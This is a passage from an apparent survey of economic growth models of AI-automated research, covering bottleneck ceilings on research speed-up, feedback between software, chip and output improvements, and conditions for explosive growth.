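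| Ideas in the world | Ideas one researcher can use | Possible combinations | Growth, q near zero | Growth, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | about 1,000 | 6.9% | 10% |
| 400 | 20 | about 1 million | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| 1,600 | 40 | about 1 trillion | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| 6,400 | 80 | about 10^24 | 0.9% | 40% |

With q at 0.1, growth first slows and then rises without limit, even though people are still necessary and their number stays constant. Agrawal and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the number of combinations eventually overwhelms any search technology, so that q falls back to zero. They find this assumption appealing partly because unbounded growth would break any reasonable growth model. Because they assumed the steady growth in their model, it is not evidence that better search cannot cause unbounded growth.

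More recently, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, split research into four stages and multiplied their productivities:

growth rate of A = ω × P, where ω = questions × ideas × designs × tests

In their main example, a team looks for a drug that binds to a malfunctioning protein. The question comes from the lack of a treatment, and the idea is a family of molecules that might work. An AI model then proposes particular molecules, and the team tests them in the laboratory. If better AI raises the chance that a proposed molecule works from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the team needs a tenth as many tests on average. People choose which questions are worth asking, discard impossible designs and weigh a drug's effectiveness against its safety.

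Agrawal and colleagues expect the largest gains from AI where data are plentiful and the goal is clear, as in predicting the shapes of proteins, and smaller gains in theoretical physics. When AI becomes useful for more tasks, only scientists trained to use it benefit directly, so the same advance raises output more where a larger share of the workforce has that training.

In this equation, doubling ω permanently doubles the growth rate. Agrawal and colleagues would call a rise in growth from 2 to 4 per cent transformational. But this result depends on Romer's assumption that β is zero. If ideas get harder to find, doubling ω raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate.

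Multiplying the stages also understates bottlenecks, which Agrawal and colleagues emphasise in their text. In their equation, a tenfold improvement in design raises output tenfold no matter how slow testing is. If the four stages took equal time and ran one after another, making design ten times faster would speed up the whole process by only 29 per cent.

The most important assumption is that humans will continue to provide judgement. Agrawal and colleagues assume that effective judgement across all scientific tasks will remain hard for AI for about ten years, but they don't rule out that AI will eventually acquire it. To support a continuing human role, they cite Cavalli's finding that after the protein-prediction system AlphaFold appeared, specialist laboratories hired more biologists to check and interpret its results.

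Agrawal and colleagues also discuss ARC, a set of visual puzzles that require the solver to infer a rule from a few cases. They regard it as a model of the guesswork behind new hypotheses. When its second version appeared in 2025, AI systems at first scored in the low single digits. By January 2026 the best of them solved 54 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for an individual person. Agrawal and colleagues still expected people to keep an advantage across the wider range of judgement. The puzzles test only a small part of scientific judgement, but such fast progress weakens the case for assuming that judgement will always be a human task.

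### When a worker is the same as capital

Suppose AI can do every research task as well as a person, and the economy can buy more of it. In the worker equation, AI copies eventually far outnumber people, and P + N is practically equal to N. In the capital equation, full automation means that b is 1, so people's exponent is zero and only machines remain. With N and M both standing for the AI that output can buy, the two equations become the same:

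growth rate of A = M^λ × A^(−β)

Output pays for M, so M is proportional to A × L, where L is the number of workers producing goods. Substituting this gives

growth rate of A = A^(λ−β) × L^λ

Treating AI as a worker therefore leads to the same forecast as treating it as capital. The tool equation changes in a similar way if AI also acquires judgement, because AI copies could then count as scientists in P.

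The forecasts differ when AI can do only some of the work. A system that fully replaces people in data analysis is a worker in that task, but it is capital with b below 1 in research as a whole. Whether AI is called a worker or capital therefore matters less than whether research still needs human input and how far machines can make up for a shortage of it, which depends on σ.

### When automated research transforms growth

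If AI automates research while people still produce the goods, growth explodes only when r is above 1. When r is exactly 1, a constant population can sustain constant growth. Since the estimate of r for the whole American economy is about one third, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research might not transform growth on its own.

Trammell and Korinek also give reasons why r could be higher once machines do the research. Human brains exchange information slowly, so twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much. A larger AI system can work as a single unit, which might raise λ. It might also consider larger combinations of ideas than a person can hold in mind, which would lower β. Both effects are plausible, but Trammell and Korinek have no estimate of their size. Together, the effects would have to more than triple r to take it from one third to above 1. The case for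 r above 1 is stronger if the research concerns chips and software, where measured returns are already above 1, and if progress there does not depend on slower fields.

Other constraints could prevent an explosion even with a high r. For example, AI research may need data from ordinary economic activity, such as records of how people learn on the job. Even millions of excellent AI researchers would then eventually have to wait for the economy to generate more data.

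Some experiments also have to be done in sequence, so in some models adding researchers only moves the growth rate towards a fixed ceiling. If today's researchers already achieve 80 per cent of the maximum, even an unlimited number would raise growth by only a quarter. The data of Bloom and colleagues are consistent with this case because they identify only the ratio of λ to β. Both could be close to zero, which would mean that extra researchers add little but ideas are not getting harder to find. AI might raise the ceiling by making research easier to run in parallel, but nobody knows by how much.

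The threat of early replacement by a rival, which Aghion and colleagues discuss in their appendix, could also limit growth. Many models built on this idea already treat capital as the only input to research and still predict steady growth, because firms stop investing when they expect rivals to overtake them too soon. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the choice between radical and incremental research. AI gives firms access to more distant fields of knowledge, but it also speeds up product replacement, which shortens the monopolies that reward radical innovations.

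Trammell and Korinek expect that even an acceleration that would fade if only research were automated could become permanent in practice, because machines that can do all productive work are possible in principle and faster research would bring them sooner.

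## Theory: the most that research can speed up while people do part of it

As long as people do some of the research, their part limits how fast the whole can go. Benjamin Jones calculates that limit for a single laboratory, company or research field. His model shows how much more progress the same research budget buys just after AI improves than just before, whereas growth models usually follow an economy over decades.

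### A laboratory with a fixed budget

The laboratory aims to improve one outcome, which can be as narrow as the shape of a protein or as broad as life expectancy. It must complete many tasks to make progress. People can do all of them and machines can do some, where "machines" includes microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI. The laboratory takes wages and machine prices as given and divides its budget between tasks to make the fastest progress.

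How much AI helps depends on three quantities: the automation share, machine productivity and the strength of bottlenecks. Machine productivity is how much of a task machines complete per dollar, compared with people. Bottlenecks are stronger the further the elasticity of substitution between research tasks (σ) is below 1.

The model averages machine productivity over many tasks, and the result is lower than an ordinary average. If σ is 0.5 and machines become 100 times as productive at half of their tasks but no better at the other half, overall machine productivity rises by a factor of only 3.3, compared with about 50 for an ordinary average. The increase is small because the unimproved tasks now take about 90 per cent of the money spent on machines.

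Exam scores can also overstate how useful AI is in research. In *AI in Research & Development* (2026), a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones pointed out that 98 per cent is an excellent mark in a mathematics test, but the other 2 per cent can ruin a project. For example, a rocket with a thousand good parts still can't fly without an engine.

### Deriving the ceiling

When a task becomes 1 per cent cheaper than the others, the laboratory does about σ per cent more of it, so it spends about 1 − σ per cent less on it. Relative spending on each task is therefore proportional to the task's unit cost raised to the power 1 − σ. Let one unit of any task cost 1 when a person does it and c when a machine does it, and let b be the automation share. Adding up all the tasks gives

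J = b × c^(1−σ) + (1 − b)

The first term represents spending on machines and the second spending on people. If a share s of the budget goes to machines, the first term is a share s of J. One unit of overall research costs J^(1/(1−σ)), so the amount of research that a fixed budget buys is proportional to J^(−1/(1−σ)).

Now suppose AI becomes infinitely good and does all the machine tasks. Then c falls to zero and the first term disappears. If people keep only a fraction h of their tasks, the retained share, the second term shrinks to h times its old size. J is now h(1 − s) times what it was, which gives

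maximum speed-up = [h × (1 − s)]^(−1/(1−σ))

Labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in American and OECD statistics, so Jones sets s at one third. The main examples set σ at 0.5, which Jones's earlier statistical work suggests for a typical field, and this makes the exponent −2. If AI takes over no new tasks, h is 1 and progress can speed up by a factor of at most 2.25. The maximum rises to 4 if AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks, and to 225 if it takes over 90 per cent.

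Real machines will be better than today's by some finite factor. The next table shows the resulting speed-up, assuming, as Jones does, that machines do half of all tasks at the start.

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Machines no better | 10 times better | 100 times better | Infinitely good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
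| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | no limit |

When people keep most of their tasks, a hundredfold improvement in AI brings research close to its maximum speed, and further improvement adds almost nothing. When people keep only a tenth of their tasks, the same improvement brings research to about a quarter of its maximum speed. Improving AI therefore speeds up research most where AI already does most of the work.

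### What a tenfold acceleration requires

Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast, by comparison with the industrial revolution, which raised growth to roughly 10 to 20 times its rate before 1700. With s at one third and σ at 0.5, the ceiling reaches 10 when h is 0.47. A tenfold speedup therefore requires AI to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks, however good it is at them.

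Beyond that threshold, the productivity required of AI falls quickly. If AI does 60 per cent of the human tasks, it must become roughly 100 times as productive. At 80 per cent, about 10 times is enough, and at 100 per cent, 4.4 times. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI systems working at 10 to 100 times human speed. In Jones's example, even these systems would not make research ten times as fast if more than half of today's human tasks had to happen outside a computer.

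The threshold of one half depends heavily on σ.

| σ between tasks | Ceiling, no new tasks | Ceiling, AI takes 25% | Ceiling, AI takes 90% | Human tasks AI must take for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 48 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 225 | 53% |
| 2/3 | 3.4 | 8 | 3,375 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 7.6 | 32 | about 760,000 | 5% |

If σ were 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, AI would have to take over 70 per cent of human tasks. If σ were 1 or more, there would be no ceiling.

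These figures describe the initial speed-up, which fades unless AI keeps improving or taking over more tasks. With β at 3, as in the economy-wide estimate, a permanent tenfold increase in research effort eventually raises technology to 2.2 times its old path. Once technology reaches twice its old path, growth is only 1.25 times as fast as before. For computer chips, with β at about 0.2, growth would still be 8.7 times as fast at that point. Jones's definition is therefore easier to meet than a literal repeat of the industrial revolution, which raised growth for centuries.

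### AI is only one kind of machine

The third of research spending that does not go to labour also pays for buildings, materials and electricity, which better AI does not directly improve. Jones therefore considers a case in which AI does only half of the non-labour tasks. If AI becomes infinitely good at that half and takes over no human tasks, the maximum speed-up falls from 2.25 times to 1.44 times.

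An increase of that size would raise growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year. Jones calls such gains "economically meaningful" and calculates that 150 years at 2.6 per cent would raise living standards about fiftyfold. At 1.8 per cent, they would rise about fifteenfold. But a single improvement in AI would not sustain 2.6 per cent for that long.

Other equipment matters even more once AI takes over human work. Jones notes that it makes the largest speed-ups harder to reach, and the same method gives the size of the effect. With σ at 0.5, the ceiling is 1/u², where u is the share of today's budget spent on tasks that AI leaves unchanged, whether people or equipment do them. If AI takes over 90 per cent of the human tasks but only half of the non-labour tasks, u is 0.07 for people plus 0.17 for equipment. The ceiling is then about 18 instead of 225, and a tenfold acceleration requires AI to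 take over 78 per cent of the human tasks instead of 53 per cent. If AI improves none of the existing non-labour tasks, progress speeds up at most ninefold, even if AI replaces every researcher.

The ceiling therefore differs between fields. In pure mathematics and software design, nearly all the tasks are cognitive. If AI could take over everything except 5 per cent of current spending, research could go at most 400 times as fast. To develop a cancer drug, researchers find the mutation that drives the cancer, work out what the affected protein does, look for a compound that blocks it without serious side effects, and test that compound in cells, animals and people. If such experiments take 60 per cent of the budget and AI leaves them unchanged, research can go at most 2.8 times as fast. Both budget shares are illustrative, but the contrast would hold for quite different ones. Software that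 needs large experiments is closer to the drug case, which is why Whitfill and Wu ask whether thinking can replace research compute.

How much AI speeds up research depends on which outcome one measures. AlphaFold solved most of the narrow problem of predicting a protein's shape. In the San Francisco Fed talk, Jones called it a huge achievement but did not expect it to make cancer drug discovery ten times better, because so many experimental steps come after the prediction.

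Slow fields can also hold back the whole economy. Suppose half of the economy, by spending, depends on fields where progress becomes ten times as fast, and nothing changes for the other half. Productivity growth at first becomes 5.5 times as fast. But if the two halves are complements, overall growth falls back towards the slow rate because of Baumol's cost disease. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck", because slow tasks limit each field and slow fields limit the economy.

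### When machines are barely cheaper than people

The first column of speed-ups in the earlier table shows that if machines take over every human task but get no better, research goes only 2.25 times as fast. In that example, machines start with half the tasks and a third of the budget, which implies that they do four times as much per dollar as people. Full automation extends this fourfold advantage to the other half of the work.

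Automation speeds up research much less when machines have a smaller cost advantage over people. If machines did only 10 per cent more work per dollar than people, automating the remaining half of the tasks would speed up research by 5 per cent. If machines cost as much as people for the same work, automating those tasks would not speed up research at all.

In the model, a laboratory's accounts can be used to measure how much cheaper machines are than people. If machines do half the tasks and use half the budget, they are no cheaper. The smaller their share of spending relative to their share of tasks, the more the laboratory gains by using them more widely.

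Jones assumes that machines have the same average advantage in newly automated tasks as in old ones. This may be too optimistic, because laboratories have good reason to first automate the tasks that offer the largest savings. A new kind of AI could still have a large advantage from the start in tasks that no earlier machine could do.

### The supply of researchers

In the San Francisco Fed talk, Jones gave a simpler example in which research becomes infinitely productive at half of its tasks and stays the same at the rest. With σ at 0.5, progress only doubles, because the harmonic average of one and infinity is two.

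The paper's formula gives a fourfold speed-up for the same case. The results differ because the talk leaves the resources for the slow tasks unchanged, while in the paper the laboratory no longer has to pay for the infinitely productive half and can spend twice as much on the rest. If machines already did the fast half, doubling spending on the slow half means hiring twice as many people at the old wage.

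One laboratory can do that, but all laboratories together may not find enough trained researchers. If the total number of researchers cannot rise, the maximum speed-up falls by the machines' original share of the budget, which is one third here. The maximums of 2.25, 4 and 225 become 1.5, 2.7 and 150, and a tenfold speed-up requires AI to automate 61 per cent of the human tasks.

Jones defends the assumption of fixed prices by pointing out that research is only about 3 per cent of the economy. This is reasonable for electricity or office space, because research buys little of the total supply. The argument is weaker for specialists whose training takes a decade. If their number stays the same, the money that laboratories save on machines goes to higher pay for the specialists. Huiyu Li, an economist at the San Francisco Fed, made the related point after the talk that being a bottleneck gives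 workers a kind of job security.

Society could also spend more on research, since each dollar would buy more progress. The model does not fix the size of the budget, so its ceilings apply to progress per dollar. But the same shortage of researchers would limit what a larger budget could achieve.

### If people get better at the tasks they keep

Jones holds people's productivity constant. AI may well raise it, for instance by helping scientists choose their next experiment. In the model, the ceiling rises in proportion to people's productivity at the tasks they keep. If AI made researchers twice as productive at those tasks, the fourfold ceiling would become eightfold, and AI would have to take over only 33 per cent of the human tasks for a tenfold acceleration. The assumption of constant productivity therefore matters about as much as the exact value of h.

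If a modeller instead splits each of these tasks into an AI part and a human part, the same gain appears as a lower retained share. Counting the gain both ways would make the ceiling too high.

Jones also assumes that people are equally productive at every task, so a tenth of the human tasks takes a tenth of researchers' time. In a real laboratory, h should be the share of current staff costs spent on the tasks people keep, not the share of tasks they keep. If AI takes over nine tasks out of ten but the remaining one takes half of researchers' time, h is 0.5 and the ceiling is 9 instead of 225.

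This matters for the tests that Jones would use to measure automation. One of them, PaperBench, divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks, of which the best AI system in 2025 could do 21 per cent. Calculating the retained share from such a result also requires knowing how long people spend on each task.

More money cannot speed up every task. In Jones's model, ten times the spending on a task produces ten times as much of it, but ten times the money would not shorten a five-year follow-up of patients to six months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives long training runs as an example from AI research, and lists such slow processes separately from tasks that are hard to automate. Where slow processes matter, progress can stay below Jones's ceiling even if laboratories have plenty of staff.

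### A list of tasks that changes

Research tasks change when the tools improve. In a published comment on the paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall (2025) describes, by Jones's account, how computing transformed key tasks in particle physics while people continued to do a high share of the important work. One explanation is that new tools create new tasks for people.

Checking AI's work can add to the share of research that people still do. Suppose AI takes over half of the human tasks, but checking its results takes a fifth of the staff time that all the human tasks took before. The retained share is then effectively 0.7 instead of 0.5, and the ceiling on the speedup falls from 9 to 4.6. Jones expects laboratories to add such checks where mistakes have serious consequences, and suggests that AI systems able to verify their own results would reduce the need for human checks.

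The example from physics is weaker evidence for a low ceiling than it may seem. Some of the new work physicists took on was supervising computers, but some of it made possible experiments that nobody could have attempted before. Progress can become much faster while the human share stays constant, if projects become much more ambitious. Hall's point does show that one cannot work out the future retained share by crossing automated tasks off today's list.

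AI may also make some tasks unnecessary. If a simulation reliably predicted how a drug behaves in the body, laboratories could skip some animal experiments instead of doing them faster. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek suggest that Jones's analysis might not fully capture such changes in method. They cite a chapter in which Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan describe how algorithms could turn researchers' hunches into testable hypotheses.

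The same introduction credits Jones with showing that experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption limit innovation even if AI's intelligence is unlimited. Jones's paper shows only how much a given set of slow tasks limits progress, but which tasks will stay slow is a matter of judgement.

Progress that AI brings about may also reduce the retained share. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of chips do AI research, and σ between tasks is below 1. Each 1 per cent improvement in technology makes AI more efficient and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by a constant percentage. If that percentage is 1 and σ is 0.5, the ceiling on research effort rises by 2 per cent with each 1 per cent improvement in technology.

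As long as AI's own input keeps up and no effort is duplicated, research then speeds up if β is below 2 and slows down if it is above 2. β is estimated to be well below 2 for chips and above 2 for the whole economy. *Bridging Distant Ideas* mentions another growth model from 2026 with a similar result, in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. People can therefore limit the speed of research at every moment while that limit rises at an increasing rate.

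## Theory: feedback between software, chips and output

The models discussed so far treat research as a single activity with a single value of r, the returns to research, but AI progress depends on several kinds of research at once. Better software lets the same chips run more AI systems, better designs give each chip more computing power, and a richer economy can buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how these activities speed each other up. It finds that growth can become explosive while people still do most of the work, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 1.

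### A single field that improves itself

Suppose AI does all software research, while the number and quality of chips stay the same. Let S be the efficiency of the software. Software that needs half as much computing runs twice as many AI researchers, so their number is proportional to S, and the idea production function becomes

growth rate of S = S^λ × S^(−β) = S^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates only if r = λ/β is above 1. Doubling S doubles the number of AI researchers. If they don't duplicate each other's effort, then with r at 0.5 the next doubling of S needs four times as much work as the last and takes twice as long. With r at 2, it needs only 1.4 times as much work and takes 0.7 times as long. If the first doubling took a year and r stayed at 2 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 3.4 years.

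The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. In this equation, diminishing returns can prevent one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives two examples of gains that AI developers could make only once: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of that data.

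### Fields that speed each other up

The feedback is stronger if AI also works on chip design. Total AI labour is software efficiency times chip performance times the number of chips, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. If r is 0.6 in both fields, a 1 per cent rise in AI labour eventually improves software and chips by 0.6 per cent each, which raises AI labour by a further 1.2 per cent. Progress therefore accelerates, although it would slow down if AI improved only one of the two. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, had used the same rule, adding up the r values of all the feedback loops that AI drives.

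If AI takes over only a share b of the human tasks in a field and σ is 1, a 1 per cent increase in AI labour raises research effort there by b per cent, so the field contributes b × r to the total.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also allow fields to help each other in more complicated patterns. They put the effects in a matrix, where each entry is the percentage by which 1 per cent more of one input speeds up the accumulation of another. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that growth accelerates without outside help if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the linked effects reinforce themselves, is above 1. When every loop runs through the same stock of AI labour, as it does here, the test reduces to a sum.

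### Output that buys more chips

AI labour also helps produce ordinary goods and services, and part of that output pays for chips. If AI does a share b of the tasks that people do now, 1 per cent more AI labour raises total labour input by b per cent. Output rises by less at first, because labour accounts for only about 60 per cent of income. But some of the extra output is invested in new buildings and equipment, and output eventually rises by the full b per cent. Production therefore has a weight of 1.

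Research outside software and chips raises total factor productivity. For this research, r is about 0.32, the estimate for the whole American economy. With the same build-up of capital, each 1 per cent rise in productivity raises output by about 1.67 per cent, so this field's weight is 0.32 × 1.67, or about 0.53.

Adding the four contributions gives the condition for explosive growth:

1 × b(software) + 5 × b(chips) + 0.53 × b(other research) + 1 × b(production) > 1

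Each b is the share of today's human tasks that AI takes over, so existing machinery does not count towards it.

| Where AI takes over human tasks | Weight | Share needed if AI takes over nothing elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | about 1 | nearly 100% |
| Chip research | 5 | 20% |
| Other research | 0.53 | not possible |
| Production of goods and services | 1 | 100%, which only just reaches the threshold |
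| All four equally | 7.53 in total | 13% |

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write that automating a task in chip research matters about ten times as much as automating one in the production of final goods. The weights imply a ratio of five for that comparison, and a ratio close to ten between chip research and other research.

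The 13 per cent threshold is far below those in the earlier models. Without the software and chip terms, AI would have to automate 65 per cent of human tasks, the same share that Aghion and colleagues' condition gives when labour earns 60 per cent of income. Adding software lowers the threshold to 40 per cent, and adding chips lowers it to 13 per cent. With both terms included, the threshold would be 39 per cent if software and chip research had the same weight as other research, 0.53. Trammell and Korinek start from the economy-wide estimate of r, which helps explain why they are more doubtful that automating research alone can transform growth.

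Growth rises well before automation reaches the threshold, slowly at first and then steeply. With these weights and a steadily growing population, automation of 4 per cent everywhere multiplies long-run output growth by 1.4, 8 per cent by 2.3 and 12 per cent by 9. The result at 8 per cent is close to the doubling that Davidson and colleagues report for that level.

For comparison, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites an Anthropic report that, as of August 2026, AI completed 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work with only high-level supervision. Even if all of that work counted as automated software research, it would add only 0.26 to the sum. AI would still have to take over about 11 per cent of human tasks in chip research, other research and production.

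### How soon an explosion could come

In the paper's simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the human tasks everywhere else, and output reaches infinity within six years. The sum in this case is 1 + 0.05 × 6.53, or about 1.33. Without the 5 per cent, the sum would be about 1, the borderline between steady and accelerating growth, so a small amount of automation outside software is enough to make growth accelerate.

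The date of the explosion is very sensitive to how far the sum exceeds 1. If technology in a single self-improving field at first triples every year, roughly the recent pace of progress in AI algorithms, it reaches infinity in less than four years when r is 1.33. It takes 19 years when r is 1.05 and about 92 when r is 1.01. Davidson and colleagues warn that an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to explode.

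Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects to the prediction that technology becomes infinite at a finite date. The equations assume that every improvement immediately speeds up the next one, but in practice someone has to design, build or train the improved system first. If each round of this loop takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so technology stays finite. It can reach infinity at a finite date only if the length of a round shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit before that date.

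Ord still expects growth to be faster than exponential while the rounds get shorter, followed by steady exponential growth at a much higher rate once they cannot get any shorter. The objection therefore allows a dramatic acceleration, but it affects the six-year date. According to Ord, a round can take seconds when AI rewrites the software tools around a model, months when it improves training methods, and decades when the goal is a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology. Chip research has by far the largest weight in the condition, and some of its rounds are the slowest. If each new generation of chips took two years, there would be time for only three in six years.

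### When human tasks become bottlenecks

All these thresholds assume that σ is 1. If σ is below 1, AI's share of spending in each field falls as AI labour grows, so each field contributes less to the sum. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening" and consider such bottlenecks an important feature of the economics of AI.

Suppose that σ is 0.5 and AI takes over 20 per cent of human tasks in every field, well above 13 per cent. At the start, each automated task gets as much AI labour as each human task gets human labour, so AI accounts for 20 per cent of spending on labour and the sum is 1.5. The acceleration ends long before AI labour has grown tenfold, when its share of that spending is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.8), or 2.4 per cent, and the sum is 0.18.

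The scenario in the simulation is almost as fragile. After a tenfold increase in AI labour, fully automated software research still contributes about 1, but the contribution from 5 per cent automation elsewhere falls from 0.33 to 0.03, which leaves the sum close to the borderline.

The paper's answer is that AI may keep taking over new tasks. Suppose that each 1 per cent increase in AI labour shrinks the remaining human tasks by x per cent. People then concentrate on fewer tasks, and effort in each field eventually rises by x/(1 − σ) per cent, up to a maximum of 1 per cent. This number takes the place of b in the condition. With σ at 0.5 and the same x everywhere, growth is explosive if

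7.53 × 2x > 1

so x must be above 0.066. Each doubling of AI labour then has to remove at least 4.5 per cent of the human tasks that remain. With σ at 0.3, it has to remove at least 6.2 per cent.

This requirement is modest. With σ at 0.5, it would be met even if people still did 63 per cent of their original tasks when AI labour had grown a thousandfold, and 40 per cent when it had grown a millionfold. But automation must never stop, because if some tasks always need a person, however few, x and the sum eventually fall to zero. Even then, research could first become many times faster if people kept only a small share of their tasks, as Benjamin Jones's ceilings show.

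*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* examines whether automation is fast enough in AI research alone, with a fixed stock of chips and σ at 0.61. It uses time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The paper combines this trend with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates 60 per cent of the remaining human work.

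An explosion in that model requires two returns to be above 1. The return on automation is how fast research raises the limit that human tasks impose, and the return on efficiency is how fast research increases the amount of AI labour that the same chips can supply. The paper's central estimates are 3.45 for automation and only 1.07 for efficiency. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs, and the return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 per cent.

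If these estimates are right, slow automation is a smaller obstacle than diminishing returns to software research. The automation estimate depends on the assumption that a task's length alone determines whether AI can do it. But choosing a research direction may take a scientist an afternoon and still be harder to automate than a programming task that takes a week.

### How firm the weights are

Davidson and colleagues take the returns to research from Bloom and colleagues and from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The weight of about 1 for software is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists published estimates of r for several kinds of software:

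| Kind of software | Central estimate of r | Range | Share of software research that AI would have to do for an explosion on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | not possible |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 79% |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 53% |

The last column uses the central estimates, again with σ at 1. The threshold for equal automation is similar under both, at 14 per cent with the chess estimate and 12 per cent with the language-model estimate. But the choice of estimate determines whether software research alone can set off an explosion.

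The 13 per cent figure depends much more on chips. The value of 5 is the return on all inputs to chip research, including equipment and materials. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues estimated that if human thinking made up 60 per cent of these inputs, the return on thinking alone would be about 3. With a weight of 3, equal automation would have to reach 18 per cent instead of 13, and automation of chip research alone would have to reach 33 per cent instead of 20. They also expected returns to fall as chip designers use up the easier improvements and approach the limits of current technology.

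Errors in the weights may also reinforce each other. If extra intelligence does little for research because experiments are the constraint, all the research weights are too high. The sum also leaves out whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of chips for experiments.

The six-year date also relies on unrealistic investment rates. The share of output spent on chips is not part of the condition for an explosion, but it affects how soon one arrives. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled about every seven months since 2022. Output has grown far more slowly, and as Cunningham and colleagues point out, AI companies pay for most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue. Such growth cannot continue for long, because if spending on chips began at 1 per cent of output and doubled every year relative to output, it would absorb the entire economy in less than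 seven years.

### Training compute

In the model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, more computing power means more AI workers of the same kind. It leaves out training compute, the computing power developers use to create an AI model. This could make the forecast too low, because better chips also let developers train more capable AI. Davidson and colleagues suggested in 2025 that this effect might double the returns to chip research. Ord similarly describes such models as explosions of labour, since they include the amount of work AI can do but not gains in its intelligence.

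The omission could also make the forecast too high. Some better algorithms work only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. While A is below T, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once A exceeds T, further discoveries add nothing until developers have more chips for training. A shortage of data could have a similar effect. AI might also become very good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work, in which case software could accelerate while output, and the money for new chips, did not.

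Cunningham and colleagues include training compute in their model and use it to estimate how strong the software loop is today. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In past data, raising a model's score by one point took about 15 per cent more training compute, and they assume that 15 per cent better algorithms would raise it by the same amount. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled every year, which implies an r of about 1, so 15 per cent better algorithms require about 15 per cent more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a model that scores one point higher makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

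Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Taken at face value, this is a gain of 9 per cent per point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger. An average over 16 points would not show a recent increase, so the latest models could be closer to the threshold than 9 per cent suggests.

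## Simulation from the history of automation

How soon growth could accelerate also depends on the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti estimate how quickly machines took over tasks in the American economy after 1950 and how much growth resulted, then project the same process into the future. They have revised the paper several times, most recently in November 2026, and its numbers have changed.

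The March 2026 version sets σ between tasks at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti treat the economy-wide elasticity as an upper bound on σ, and most of the estimates they cite for it lie between 0.3 and 0.7. They also point to the share of American business income that pays for computers. If computing easily replaced other inputs, this share should have risen as computing became cheaper. It rose from 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, although computers spread to more tasks.

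### An account of past growth

In this model, a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine is as cheap as a person. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving while a person would have improved very little. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is therefore

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

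The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and all other sources of productivity growth. The lead is how much faster machines improve than people, in percentage points per year.

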